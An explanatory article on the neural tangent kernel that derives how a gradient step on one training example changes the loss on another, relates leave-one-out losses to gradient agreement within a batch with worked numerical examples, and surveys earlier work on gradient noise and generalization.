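# How a gradient step on one training example changes the loss on another: the neural tangent kernel account

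## One gradient step and its effect on another example

The neural tangent kernel measures how strongly a small training step on one input changes a neural network's output on another. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) named it in *Neural Tangent Kernel* while studying how very wide networks train. Researchers have since used it in ordinary networks too, to trace how training on one example affects others.

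A gradient step on one example changes the loss on others because all examples share the same parameters. A network that classifies handwritten digits uses the same weights for every image, so adjusting them to improve its answer on a picture of a 4 also changes its answers on 9s and 0s. The neural tangent kernel gives a formula for this change that is accurate when the step is small enough. Experiments are needed to determine whether the steps used in practice are small enough.

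### The model, the loss and the step

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Let the vector $w$ hold all $d$ parameters. For an input $x$, the network computes an output $f(w,x)$, a vector of $p$ numbers. For example, $p=10$ for a digit classifier that outputs one score per digit, and $p=1$ for a network that predicts a house price.

Each training example pairs an input with a target $y$, the answer that the network should give. A loss function measures how far the network's output $f$ is from the target. The simplest is squared loss, $\tfrac12(f-y)^2$. Classifiers more often use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class.

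Write $\ell_a(w)$ for the loss on example $a$. Its per-example gradient $g_a$ is the list of $d$ partial derivatives of $\ell_a$, one for each parameter. Every entry gives the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter alone increases. Gradient descent moves the parameters the opposite way:

$$w^{+} = w - \eta\, g_c .$$

Here $c$ is the updated example, on which the step is taken, and the positive learning rate $\eta$ scales the step. In practice, training usually averages the gradients of a batch of examples before each step. To first order, the effect of a batch step is the average of the effects its examples would have individually, so a single updated example is enough to show the mechanism.

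The calculation needs only the straight-line approximation from calculus. For a function $h$ of one variable, a small shift $\delta$ changes $h$ by about $h'(w)\,\delta$, with an error proportional to $\delta^2$. With many parameters, the product becomes a dot product between the gradient and the shift. A gradient step on $c$ therefore changes the loss on $c$ by about $-\eta\, g_c^\top g_c$. This is minus a sum of squares times the step size $\eta$, so a sufficiently small step lowers the loss on $c$ unless the gradient is already zero. The textbook *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) derives the same guarantee for the loss on a whole training set. The loss on a different example $a$, the observed example, may rise or fall.

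### Residual, Jacobian and kernel block

The loss depends on the parameters only through the network's outputs, so each gradient splits into two factors, one for how wrong the outputs are and one for how the outputs change with the parameters.

The first factor is the output residual $r_a$, the gradient of the loss on $a$ with respect to the $p$ outputs. For the half-squared loss, it is prediction minus target, so it is zero when the network is right and $-1$ when the prediction is one unit too low. For cross-entropy, it is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with a one at the correct class and zeros elsewhere. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* calls this quantity the "error factor", while *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on effects between examples, treats it as a "gap" between prediction and supervision.

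The second factor is the per-example Jacobian $J_a$, a matrix with $p$ rows and $d$ columns. Row $i$ holds the derivatives of output $i$ with respect to every parameter. The Jacobian depends on the input and on the current parameters, but not on the target. The chain rule joins the two factors:

$$g_a = J_a^\top r_a .$$

For a pair of examples, the kernel block is the product of one Jacobian with the transpose of the other:

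$$K_{ac} = J_a J_c^\top .$$

The block for examples $a$ and $c$ is a $p$ by $p$ matrix, however many parameters the network has. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the dot product of the parameter derivatives of output $i$ on example $a$ with those of output $j$ on example $c$. It is large when the same parameters strongly affect both outputs, and it doesn't depend on the loss function. The blocks for all pairs of examples in a dataset form the empirical neural tangent kernel, where "empirical" means that the derivatives come from an actual network at its current parameters.

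### From the step to the change in loss

The derivation follows the effect of the step from the parameters to the outputs on $a$, and from there to the loss on $a$. The step on $c$ shifts the parameters by

$$w^{+}-w = -\eta\, g_c = -\eta\, J_c^\top r_c .$$

The Jacobian of $a$ converts a small shift in the parameters into a shift in the outputs on $a$:

$$f_a(w^{+})-f_a(w) = J_a\,(w^{+}-w) + O(\eta^2) = -\eta\, K_{ac}\, r_c + O(\eta^2).$$

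The residual of $a$ then converts the shift in its outputs into a shift in its loss:

$$\ell_a(w^{+})-\ell_a(w) = -\eta\; r_a^\top K_{ac}\, r_c + O(\eta^2).$$

The number $r_a^\top K_{ac}\, r_c$ is the pairwise kernel term. Since $g_a = J_a^\top r_a$ and $g_c = J_c^\top r_c$, it equals $g_a^\top g_c$, the dot product of the two per-example gradients. *Rational ANOVA Networks* (2026), which proposes a new network architecture, uses this gradient form and notes that it applies to any model. The kernel form separates the errors from the sensitivities. Work on classifiers and language models often tracks log-probabilities instead of the loss, which adds a matrix for the softmax function. *Janus-MOPD* (2026), a study of a language model that learns from several teacher models, takes this approach.

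The $O(\eta^2)$ term is the remainder, the part of the true change that the first-order formula omits. Halving the learning rate halves the first-order term but cuts the remainder to roughly a quarter, so the relative error shrinks with the step. This scaling requires the network to be smooth enough. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* assumes a differentiable network with bounded gradients, which is slightly too weak, because the remainder of a function with only one derivative shrinks faster than $\eta$ but not necessarily as fast as $\eta^2$. Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, assume two continuous derivatives, which is sufficient. Many networks contain ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero and so have a kink where the derivative jumps. The formula still holds for these networks if the step is too short to cross a kink.

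How small the learning rate must be for the first-order approximation to be accurate depends on the constant in the $O(\eta^2)$ term. This constant varies with the network, the two examples and the point in training, so a learning rate of 0.001 can be small enough for one network and too large for another. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* argues that the first-order part dominates over one step or a short run of steps if the learning rate is relatively small, and leaves a closer study of the higher-order terms to future work.

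### What the sign and size mean

If the pairwise kernel term is positive, a small step on $c$ also lowers the loss on $a$. If it is negative, the step raises the loss on $a$. If it is zero, the two gradients are perpendicular and the loss on $a$ does not change to first order.

Suppose the model has a single output and the kernel block is positive, so that a gradient step on $c$ moves both predictions in the same direction. If both predictions are too low, the step raises both, and both losses fall. If the prediction on $a$ is too high while the one on $c$ is too low, the step still raises both, so the loss on $a$ increases. The kernel determines how strongly the two predictions move together, and the residuals determine whether that movement lowers or raises the loss on $a$.

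The same holds with many outputs. Suppose a digit classifier at the start of training gives every digit a probability of 0.1 on every image, and the kernel block between two images is a positive number $k$ times the identity matrix. Let $c$ be an image of a 4. Its residual is $-0.9$ in the entry for "4" and $0.1$ in the nine other entries. If $a$ is another 4, it has the same residual, so the pairwise kernel term is $0.9k$ and the step on $c$ lowers the loss on $a$. If $a$ is a 9, the term is $-0.1k$ and the loss on $a$ rises slightly. A larger $k$ magnifies both effects, so high similarity between two images with different labels is harmful, at least early in training.

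*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* illustrates this with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. After one step on a 4, the network assigned more probability to the class "4" when given a 9, while its predictions for a 0 barely changed. This fits the intuition that a 4 looks more like a 9 than like a 0. The thesis used a large learning rate to make the differences visible, so the experiment shows the direction of the effects but doesn't test the formula's accuracy.

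The size of the term depends on both residuals and the kernel block, and the term is zero if any of them is zero. If the network already fits $c$ perfectly, $r_c$ is zero and the step changes nothing. If it fits $a$ perfectly, the first-order change in the loss on $a$ is zero, but the outputs on $a$ may still move, because their shift $-\eta K_{ac} r_c$ does not depend on $r_a$. Any change in the loss on $a$ then comes entirely from the remainder, and under squared loss it can only be an increase, since the loss starts at zero.

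### Why the effect is the same in both directions

For plain gradient descent, the pairwise kernel term is symmetric in the two examples. Exchanging them replaces $K_{ac}$ with its transpose, $K_{ca} = J_c J_a^\top$, and so transposes the whole term, which is a single number and therefore keeps its value. The same symmetry follows from the gradient form, since $g_a^\top g_c = g_c^\top g_a$. From the same parameters and with the same learning rate, a step on $c$ therefore changes the loss on $a$ by the same amount, to first order, as a step on $a$ changes the loss on $c$.

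This symmetry applies to changes in loss but not to changes in predictions. A step on $c$ changes the outputs on $a$ in proportion to the residual of $c$ alone. A step on a badly fitted example, such as a mislabelled one, can therefore change the predictions on a well-fitted neighbour considerably, while a step on that neighbour hardly changes any predictions. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* reports that effects between pairs of digit classes were not strictly symmetric, and attributes this to the factors that multiply the kernel.

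Some other optimizers multiply the gradient by a matrix $M$, the preconditioner, before taking the step. Adam, for example, rescales the gradient separately for each parameter. The step becomes $-\eta M g_c$, and the kernel block becomes $J_a M J_c^\top$. Litman and Guo define their main kernel without a preconditioner and add one when they discuss the choice of optimizer. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* calls the same matrix a learning-rate tensor. If both steps use the same symmetric $M$, the pairwise term stays symmetric. But Adam computes its rescaling partly from the gradient it is about to apply, so a step on $a$ and a step on $c$ use slightly different matrices, and the pairwise term is no longer exactly symmetric.

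### A worked example

We can check the formula by hand on a model with two parameters and one output. Let $f(x) = w\cdot x$, with both parameters initially zero, half-squared loss and a learning rate of 0.1.

| | Updated example $c$ | Observed example $a$ |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, 0) | (3, 1) |
| Target | 1 | 1 |
| Output before the step | 0 | 0 |
| Output residual | −1 | −1 |
| Loss before the step | 0.5 | 0.5 |
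| Per-example gradient | (−1, 0) | (−3, −1) |
| Output after a step on $c$ | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Loss after a step on $c$ | 0.405 | 0.245 |

In a linear model the Jacobian is the input, so the kernel block is the dot product of the two inputs, $3\times1 + 1\times0 = 3$. The pairwise kernel term is $(-1)\times3\times(-1) = 3$, so the predicted change in the loss on $a$ is $-0.1\times3 = -0.3$.

The actual step moves the parameters from (0, 0) to (0.1, 0). The output on $a$ becomes 0.3 and its residual shrinks to $-0.7$, so its loss falls by 0.255 to $\tfrac12\times0.49 = 0.245$. The formula gives the right sign and roughly the right size, but it overstates the improvement by 0.045, or about 18% of the true change.

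All of this error comes from the last stage of the derivation. The predicted output shift of 0.3 is exact because the model is linear in its parameters. But the loss is quadratic in the output and flattens as the prediction approaches the target. The formula omits the quadratic term, which is half the square of the output shift, $\tfrac12\times0.3^2 = 0.045$. This term grows with the square of the learning rate, so a large enough step would raise the loss on $a$ even though the formula predicts a fall.

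The step also reduced the loss on $a$ more than the loss on $c$, which fell by only 0.095. The input of $a$ is larger, so its output changes more for the same change in the parameters. If the target for $a$ were $-1$ instead of 1, the kernel block would still be 3, but the residual would be $+1$ and the formula would predict that the loss on $a$ rises by 0.3. The true rise would be 0.345.

### Where the kernel comes from

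In the original work of Jacot and colleagues there is no remainder, because there are no finite steps. They studied gradient descent in continuous time, the idealisation in which the parameters flow downhill in infinitely many, infinitely short steps. They also trained on all $N$ examples at once. Under these conditions the output on any input $a$, whether or not it belongs to the training set, moves at the rate

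$$\frac{d f_a}{dt} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{c} K_{ac}\, r_c .$$

This is the output formula derived above, averaged over the training set, in the limit where the step length goes to zero. The word "kernel" comes from older methods, such as support vector machines, that predict by comparing a new input with the training inputs using a fixed similarity function. "Tangent" refers to the derivatives, which describe the linear approximation to the network at its current parameters. *Notes on Deep Learning Theory* (Golikov, 2020) describes this as moving from weight space to function space, which means tracking the network's predictions directly instead of its millions of parameters.

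However, the kernel depends on the parameters. Halverson (2026) points out in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* that the derivation takes only three lines, but the resulting kernel is a sum over every parameter, changes with time and is random because the starting weights are. Jacot and colleagues got around this by letting the hidden layers grow infinitely wide, a limit in which the kernel becomes non-random and stays constant during training. They state explicitly that it varies in a network of finite width.

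### One accurate step versus a frozen kernel

The name "neural tangent kernel" is used for both the matrix computed from a real network at its current parameters and the constant kernel that this matrix approaches as width goes to infinity. It is easy to mistake a claim about one for a claim about the other. *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022) uses "empirical" only for the first, which can change during training.

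A short enough gradient step on $c$ changes the loss on $a$ by approximately $-\eta\, r_a^\top K_{ac}\, r_c$, where the kernel is computed at the current parameters. This linear approximation holds for a smooth network of any width, at any point in training. The frozen-kernel claim is much stronger. It says that the kernel stays nearly constant throughout training, so its initial value can be used for the entire run. *Neural Tangent Kernel for Explaining NNs*, an informal note on using one-step effects to explain misclassifications, says this likely fails for real networks, and Golikov likewise describes the kernels of realistic finite networks as non-stationary.

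Neither claim implies the other. In the linear example, the kernel block is 3 for all parameter values, but the one-step formula is still off by 0.045. The formula can also be accurate when the kernel changes. The model $f(x) = u\,v\,x$, with parameters $u$ and $v$, is an example. The derivatives of its output are $vx$ and $ux$, so its kernel is $(u^2+v^2)\,x_a x_c$. If training moves both parameters from 1 to 2, the kernel grows from $2x_ax_c$ to $8x_ax_c$. The formula is still accurate for a short enough step from either point if it uses the kernel at that point. Using the initial kernel at the later point would make the prediction too small by a factor of four.

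In the infinite-width limit the two claims are almost equivalent, which may be why they are so often confused. *Tensor Programs IIb* (2021) shows that the error in the predicted output change vanishes as width grows, after any number of steps, even when the prediction uses the kernel from initialization. But the loss is still curved, as it was in the linear example, so a step of finite length leaves a remainder in the loss even in an infinitely wide network.

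*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* states that its one-step equations hold without a stable kernel. To follow effects over many steps, it adds the mild assumption that the ranking of which examples a given update affects most stays roughly the same. Litman and Guo build their theory around a kernel that changes substantially during training. Measuring a change in the kernel over a training run therefore gives strong evidence against frozen-kernel theory but hardly any against the one-step formula. The accuracy of the one-step formula depends on the length of the step and the curvature of the network and the loss along it.

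## Leave-one-out losses written as pairwise kernel terms

A network's loss on the examples it just trained on is a poor estimate of its loss on new ones, because those examples determined the step. Leave-one-out evaluation avoids this problem by holding back one example, training on the rest, measuring the loss on the held-back example, and repeating this for every example. Done directly, this takes one training run per example. For a single gradient step, however, Litman and Guo show that the average leave-one-out loss can be computed to first order from the pairwise kernel terms of one batch.

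### The expansion for a batch

Take a batch of $b$ examples at the current parameters $w$. To evaluate example $a$, step on the other $b-1$:

$$w^{+}_{-a} = w - \frac{\eta}{b-1}\, M\sum_{c\neq a} g_c .$$

The preconditioner $M$ is the identity matrix for plain gradient descent. To first order the effects of the $b-1$ gradients simply add up, so the one-step formula gives

$$\ell_a(w)-\ell_a(w^{+}_{-a}) = \frac{\eta}{b-1}\sum_{c\neq a} r_a^\top K^M_{ac}\, r_c + O(\eta^2),$$

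where $K^M_{ac}=J_a M J_c^\top$. The improvement on $a$ is $\eta$ times the average pairwise kernel term between $a$ and the other examples. Averaging over all $b$ choices of $a$ gives

$$\frac1b\sum_{a}\bigl(\ell_a(w)-\ell_a(w^{+}_{-a})\bigr) = \eta\,\Omega_B(M) + O(\eta^2),\qquad \Omega_B(M)=\frac{1}{b(b-1)}\sum_{a\neq c} r_a^\top K^M_{ac}\, r_c .$$

Litman and Guo call $\Omega_B(M)$ the off-diagonal agreement. In a $b \times b$ table of the pairwise terms, the diagonal entries are the self-terms $r_a^\top K^M_{aa} r_a$, which measure how much a step on an example lowers that example's own loss. $\Omega_B(M)$ excludes them because the step used to test $a$ leaves out $g_a$. All $b$ leave-one-out steps start from the same parameters, so $\Omega_B(M)$ can be computed from one set of per-example gradients without taking the steps.

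When $M$ is symmetric, the pairwise term is too, so the leave-one-out improvement on $a$ equals the average improvement that a step on $a$ alone would produce on the other examples. If a step on the rest of the batch raises the loss on $a$, a step on $a$ would also raise the average loss on the rest.

### Why ordinary training loss includes the self-terms

Ordinary training steps on the mean gradient $\bar g$ of all $b$ examples and then measures the loss on the same $b$ examples. To first order, the average loss falls by $\eta\,\bar g^\top M \bar g$. Expanding this product gives all $b^2$ entries of the table, including the diagonal:

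$$\bar g^\top M\bar g = \frac1b\Bigl(\frac1b\sum_a r_a^\top K^M_{aa}\, r_a\Bigr) + \frac{b-1}{b}\,\Omega_B(M).$$

A self-term equals $g_a^\top M g_a$, a squared length, so it is never negative. A small enough step therefore lowers the training loss even when the examples have nothing in common, for instance when their labels are random.

The two quantities can differ widely, as in the untrained digit classifier from the previous section. If every pair of different images has the same kernel block, $k$ times the identity, the pairwise term is $0.9k$ for two images of the same digit and $-0.1k$ for two images of different digits. If all ten digits are equally common, one random pair in ten shares a digit, so the average is $0.1\times0.9k - 0.9\times0.1k = 0$. To first order, a step lowers the loss on the images in the batch through their self-terms but doesn't change the average loss on other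 images. The off-diagonal agreement becomes positive only if the kernel is larger between images of the same digit than between images of different digits.

The self-terms have a weight of only $1/b$, but they matter in practice. *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examines methods that train a language model on a selected part of each batch. Many of these methods pick examples whose combined gradient matches the batch's mean gradient. Each example then contributes to the target it is compared with, which overstates its usefulness by an amount that grows with the noise in its gradient. Statisticians call this kind of bias "optimism", and it is why training error understates test error.

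Chen and colleagues removed the diagonal from the target. When they put it back and changed nothing else, the average score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on four tasks fell from 56.5 to 53.7. The error of the selected gradient, measured against a reference gradient from 4,096 held-out examples, more than doubled. In a separate test, they replaced 20% of the responses with responses to other prompts. These corrupted examples made up 27.5% of the selection from GradMatch, an existing method that keeps the diagonal, and 3.6% of the selection from the leave-one-out version. The first test is cleaner evidence because it changes only the diagonal.

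### Squared mean gradient minus a noise term

The off-diagonal agreement also has a form that needs no list of pairs. Leaving out $a$ changes the mean gradient from $\bar g$ to

$$\bar g_{-a} = \bar g - \frac{1}{b-1}\,(g_a-\bar g),$$

so the leave-one-out step is the ordinary step with a small push away from whatever is peculiar to $a$. That push costs $a$ some of its improvement. The average cost over the batch depends on how widely the gradients scatter around their mean, which the batch covariance measures:

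$$\Sigma_B = \frac1b\sum_a (g_a-\bar g)(g_a-\bar g)^\top .$$

Litman and Guo obtain

$$\Omega_B(M) = \bar g^\top M\bar g - \frac{1}{b-1}\operatorname{tr}(M\Sigma_B),$$

where the trace, $\operatorname{tr}$, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With $M$ equal to the identity, the formula is the squared length of the mean gradient minus the total variance of the gradients divided by $b-1$.

The subtraction corrects for sampling noise. Even if the average gradient over the whole data distribution were zero, the mean of $b$ noisy gradients would have a positive squared length. The second term removes exactly this excess in expectation. It shrinks as the batch grows, because averaging more examples leaves less noise in the mean.

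### A batch of three gradients

As an example, suppose a model has two parameters, $M$ is the identity, and the per-example gradients in a batch are $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(-1,2)$. The dot products are $1$ for examples 1 and 2, $-1$ for examples 1 and 3, and $1$ for examples 2 and 3.

| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (−1, 2) | (1/3, 1) |
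| Self-term | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8/3 |
| Improvement per unit $\eta$, step on all three | 1/3 | 4/3 | 5/3 | 10/9 |
| Improvement per unit $\eta$, step on the other two | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |

The leave-one-out improvement on example 1 is the average of its dot products with the other two, $(1-1)/2=0$. For example 2 it is $(1+1)/2=1$, and for example 3 it is $(-1+1)/2=0$. Their average is $1/3$.

The covariance formula also gives $1/3$. The squared length of the mean gradient is $1/9+1=10/9$. The gradients' average squared length is $8/3$, so their total variance is $8/3-10/9=14/9$. Dividing this variance by $b-1=2$ gives $7/9$, and subtracting that from the squared length of the mean gradient gives $10/9-7/9=1/3$.

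Ordinary training loss would fall by $10/9$ per unit $\eta$, more than three times as much, and 80% of that fall comes from the self-terms. The difference is clearest for example 3. Its loss falls the most when the step includes it, because its gradient is the longest, but does not fall when the step uses only the other two examples.

When $M$ is diagonal, the formula also splits into one contribution per parameter. Here the first parameter contributes $-1/3$ and the second $2/3$. Some of the gradients have opposite signs in the first parameter, but no two have opposite signs in the second. Litman and Guo use contributions of this kind to decide which parameters their optimizer updates.

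### From the batch to fresh data

So far, the off-diagonal agreement describes how the examples in one batch affect each other. Its connection to new data depends on exchangeability, which means that reordering the examples does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable.

Hold back example $a$ from such a batch. The remaining $b-1$ examples and $a$ have the same joint distribution as $b-1$ fresh training examples and one new test example. The expected loss on $a$ after a step on the others therefore equals the population risk, the expected loss on a fresh example, after a step on $b-1$ fresh examples. This is true for every $a$, so it is also true for the average:

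$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\frac1b\sum_a \ell_a(w^{+}_{-a})\Bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[L_{\mathcal D}(w^{+}_{b-1})\bigr].$$

Here $L_{\mathcal D}$ is the population risk, and $w^{+}_{b-1}$ are the parameters after one step from $w$ on $b-1$ fresh examples. Both expectations are conditional on the current parameters $w$.

The real training step uses $b$ examples rather than $b-1$, but this makes no difference to first order. If $\mu$ is the gradient of the population risk, the expected off-diagonal agreement is $\mu^\top M\mu$, and the expected first-order improvement in population risk is $\eta\,\mu^\top M\mu$ for any batch size. Batch size matters only at second order. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018) derive this effect in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, where gradient noise combines with the curvature of the loss to reduce the expected improvement by an amount proportional to $\eta^2$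 and inversely proportional to the batch size.

The estimate is of an average over possible batches, so it doesn't give the population risk of the network that results from the current batch. An unlucky batch can have a mean gradient that points the wrong way. A negative value on one batch also does not show that a typical step would do harm, because $M$ is positive semidefinite, meaning that $v^\top M v$ is never negative, and so $\mu^\top M\mu$ is zero or positive. The value of $-1/3$ for the first parameter in the example is an estimate of such a number, and it indicates that the batch contains too little evidence about that parameter.

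### The conditions, and what replaying data does to them

The link to population risk holds only if the batch consists of independent examples that were not used to obtain the current parameters, and the preconditioner is fixed before the batch is drawn. Replacing the leave-one-out losses with $\eta\,\Omega_B(M)$ also requires a small learning rate.

The condition on $M$ is easy to break by accident. Adam's usual rescaling depends on the current batch, so the held-back example still affects the step through $M$. Chen and colleagues avoid this by using the rescaling from the previous step. Choosing $M$ to increase the measured agreement on the current batch is a greater danger. Suppose the population gradient is zero, so that no step helps to first order. Each parameter's off-diagonal agreement then averages zero over many batches, but a rule that updates a parameter only in the batches where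 its agreement is positive would still show a positive average improvement. The covariance formula holds for such an $M$, but its value is no longer an unbiased estimate of the improvement on new data.

The examples in a batch may also not be independent. Chen and colleagues point out that if a batch contains near-copies of an example, leaving out one does not remove its content from the gradient step. They recommend removing duplicates or leaving out whole groups of near-copies.

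Most training runs outside large-scale pretraining go through their dataset several times, so their batches are fresh only in the first pass, or epoch. From the second epoch on, the parameters already depend on the examples in the batch. Leaving out a mislabelled image for one step does not undo earlier updates on it. In the extreme case, a network that has memorised its whole training set has residuals near zero, so the off-diagonal agreement is also near zero, no matter how badly the network does on new data.

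Litman and Guo acknowledge this in an appendix and bound the resulting error. The bound is a constant times the total variation distance between the distribution of the replayed batch, given the training history, and that of a fresh batch. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Here it is zero in the first epoch, but the bound is of little use afterwards. If the history records which examples the network has seen, a replayed batch can contain only those examples, whereas a fresh batch of photographs, for example, would almost never contain any of them. The distance is then at its maximum of 1, and the bound is no better than the one that already follows from assuming that the risk is bounded.

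Over random batches from a fixed training set, every pair of distinct examples is equally likely to appear together, so the expected off-diagonal agreement of a replayed batch is the average pairwise kernel term over all distinct pairs in the set. This average describes how much a gradient step on one training example currently lowers the loss on another. It may track performance on new data, but exchangeability no longer guarantees that it does.

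### How far the word "exact" applies

In their abstract, Litman and Guo claim "an exact population-risk objective from a single training run" for any architecture, loss or optimizer. Parts of the argument are exact. Expected leave-one-out loss equals population risk for a step of any length, and a theorem in the appendix extends this result to whole training runs and to cross-validation that leaves out larger groups. But using the result in its exact form requires computing the losses after real leave-one-out steps or runs, which the method is supposed to avoid. The covariance formula is also exact, as an algebraic identity that holds for any $b$ vectors.

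Litman and Guo's theorems equate the leave-one-out improvement with $\eta\,\Omega_B(M)$ plus a term of order $\eta^2$. The optimizer built on them omits the second term, so it relies on an approximation. The paper's table of notation describes the corresponding quantity for a full training run as a first-order estimate.

The three gradients in the batch arise in a linear model $f(x)=w\cdot x$ with both parameters at zero, half-squared loss, inputs equal to the gradients, and a target of $-1$ for every example. As a test, we actually took the three leave-one-out steps in this model and got the following averages.

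| Learning rate | Predicted improvement, $\eta\,\Omega_B$ | True leave-one-out improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.032 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0 |

At a learning rate of 0.1, the kernel formula overestimates the improvement in loss by about 5%. At 1 its estimate is double the true improvement, and at 2 the true improvement is zero. If the examples are fresh, the true leave-one-out losses are still a valid estimate of population risk at all three learning rates.

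### Earlier measures of gradient agreement

Researchers had been measuring agreement between per-example gradients for several years before Litman and Guo, who cite none of the three main earlier works. The oldest of these, by McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI, asked how large a batch can get before adding more examples stops speeding up training. Their answer is the gradient noise scale, in its simplified form

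$$\mathcal B_{\text{simple}} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{|G|^2},$$

where $G$ is the true gradient and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of per-example gradients. To estimate $|G|^2$ without bias, they compare the squared gradient lengths of a small and a large batch:

$$\frac{B_{\text{big}}\,|G_{\text{big}}|^2 - B_{\text{small}}\,|G_{\text{small}}|^2}{B_{\text{big}}-B_{\text{small}}}.$$

If the small batches are single examples and the large one is the whole batch, this estimate equals the off-diagonal agreement with $M$ equal to the identity. For the three gradients above, it gives $(3\times\tfrac{10}{9}-\tfrac83)/2=\tfrac13$. McCandlish and colleagues warn that the estimate is noisy because the two terms nearly cancel, so they average it over many batches.

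Their measurements also show that the effects between examples are typically small. For plain gradients, the average pairwise term between distinct examples is $|G|^2$ and the average self-term is $|G|^2+\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$, so the self-term is larger by a factor of $1+\mathcal B_{\text{simple}}$. The noise scale $\mathcal B_{\text{simple}}$ was about 50 at the start of training on MNIST and averaged about 900 over the run. On ImageNet it averaged about 30,000. At that average, an ordinary gradient step on 256 ImageNet images would lower the loss on those images, to first order, by over a hundred times as much as it lowers the expected loss on a new image. Effects between individual pairs can be much stronger than the average, which includes many positive and negative terms that cancel.

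McCandlish and colleagues did not interpret the quantity as a leave-one-out loss, and they state that their theory is about optimization, not generalization. The quantity predicted the useful batch size to within about an order of magnitude, across tasks where that size ranged from tens of examples to millions.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Why Neural Networks Generalize Well Through GSNR of Parameters*, made the connection to generalization. They define the gradient signal-to-noise ratio of a parameter as its squared mean gradient divided by the variance of its gradient across examples. They also define a one-step generalization ratio, the expected fall in test loss divided by the expected fall in training loss after one step on the whole training set. For a small learning rate and $n$ training examples, they derive

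$$\text{ratio} = 1-\frac{\sum_j \rho_j^2}{n\sum_j \mathbb{E}[\bar g_j^2]},$$

where $\rho_j^2$ is the variance of parameter $j$'s gradient across examples and $\bar g_j$ is its mean gradient over the training set. This equals the expected off-diagonal agreement divided by the expected squared length of the mean gradient. Estimated from the three-gradient batch, it is $\tfrac13\div\tfrac{10}{9}=0.3$.

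The derivation assumes that training and test gradients have the same distribution, which Liu and colleagues call the non-overfitting limit. This assumption plays the same role as the fresh-batch condition, and their experiments show what happens as it fails. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST by full-batch gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001, varying the network width, the number of training images (1,000 to 15,000) and the share of randomised labels (0 to 50%). For each setting they used ten different training sets and compared the measured ratio with the one predicted from the gradients. The two agreed closely early in training. Later the points scattered, although the correlation remained high even after 2,500 epochs. Liu and colleagues attribute the scatter to overfitting, but the comparison doesn't rule out other causes, such as growth in the second-order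 terms. It suggests that gradient agreement remains informative on replayed data even when the predictions based on it are no longer accurate.

In larger experiments on the CIFAR image datasets, the signal-to-noise ratio rose early in training with real labels and stayed low with random ones. Even with real labels, the share of examples whose gradients had the same sign for a typical parameter rose only from about 50% to about 56%. *Domain Generalization Guided by Gradient Signal to Noise Ratio of Parameters* (2023) builds on this work and notes that the earlier work offered no clear way to increase the ratio.

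*Coherent Gradients* (Chatterjee, 2020), which appeared a month after the paper by Liu and colleagues, splits the fall in training loss into self-terms and cross-terms, as above, but uses sums instead of averages. The squared length of the sum of $m$ per-example gradients of equal length grows in proportion to $m$ if they are perpendicular and to $m^2$ if they are identical. Directions that many examples share therefore dominate the step. Chatterjee argues that this is also why networks generalize, because removing one example hardly changes a direction that many others share, though it eliminates any direction that comes from that example alone.

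*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) illustrates the argument with two small datasets. In the first, each example's gradient has one component unique to that example and one that all examples share. In the second, each gradient has only a unique component, so every pairwise term between distinct examples is zero. Replacing the mean gradient with the median of each component removes the unique components and closes the gap between training and test loss on both datasets, but on the second the gap closes because the model learns nothing.

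Chatterjee trained a network on MNIST with between 0 and 100% of the labels shuffled. The network eventually fitted every version perfectly, but it took longer with more noise, and it learned correctly labelled images faster than mislabelled ones. Stronger agreement among the correct examples would produce this pattern. In a more direct test, Chatterjee used 400 sampled gradients, restricted to 600 weights, to compare how much the two groups contributed to the first ten steps. Chatterjee describes the difference as somewhat significant, "but not overwhelmingly so". According to *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022), a more extensive study by Chatterjee and Zielinski found further evidence that gradient alignment and generalization are connected, but concluded that the connection "is complicated".

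## What the first-order formula leaves out, and how large a step it allows

The pairwise kernel term gives the slope of the loss on the observed example at the start of a step. The slope changes along the step, and the first-order formula is accurate only if that change is small. The second-order term of the Taylor expansion shows how large the learning rate can be before the formula becomes inaccurate.

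### Curvature of the loss and curvature of the model

Let $H_a$ be the Hessian of the loss on $a$, the $d$ by $d$ matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the parameters. For a network with three continuous derivatives, a step on $c$ changes the loss on $a$ by

$$\ell_a(w^{+})-\ell_a(w) = -\eta\, g_a^\top g_c + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g_c^\top H_a\, g_c + O(\eta^3).$$

The remainder is therefore mostly the curvature of $a$'s loss in the direction of $c$'s gradient, multiplied by $\eta^2/2$. Because the loss depends on the parameters only through the outputs, the chain rule splits this curvature into two parts:

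$$H_a = J_a^\top B_a J_a + \sum_i r_{a,i}\,\nabla^2 f_{a,i}.$$

$B_a$ is the $p$ by $p$ matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. It is the identity for half-squared loss and $\operatorname{diag}(q)-qq^\top$ for cross-entropy, where $q$ holds the predicted probabilities. The product $J_a^\top B_a J_a$ is the curvature of the loss in the outputs, or loss curvature. The sum is the model curvature, which contains the Hessian $\nabla^2 f_{a,i}$ of each output, weighted by that output's residual.

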